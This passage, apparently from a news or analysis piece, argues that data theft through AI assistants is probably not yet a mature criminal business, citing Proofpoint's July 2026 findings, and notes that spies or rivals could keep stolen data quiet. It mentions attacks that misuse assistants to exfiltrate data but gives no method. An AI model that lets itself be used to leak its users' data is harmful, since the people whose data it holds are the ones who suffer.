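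Criminals who steal data in bulk usually try to sell it or demand a ransom, which tends to attract attention. If theft through assistants had already become a profitable business, Proofpoint would probably have found more mature tools than it did in July 2026. Spies or business rivals could keep what they stole to themselves, so this reasoning does not apply to them.
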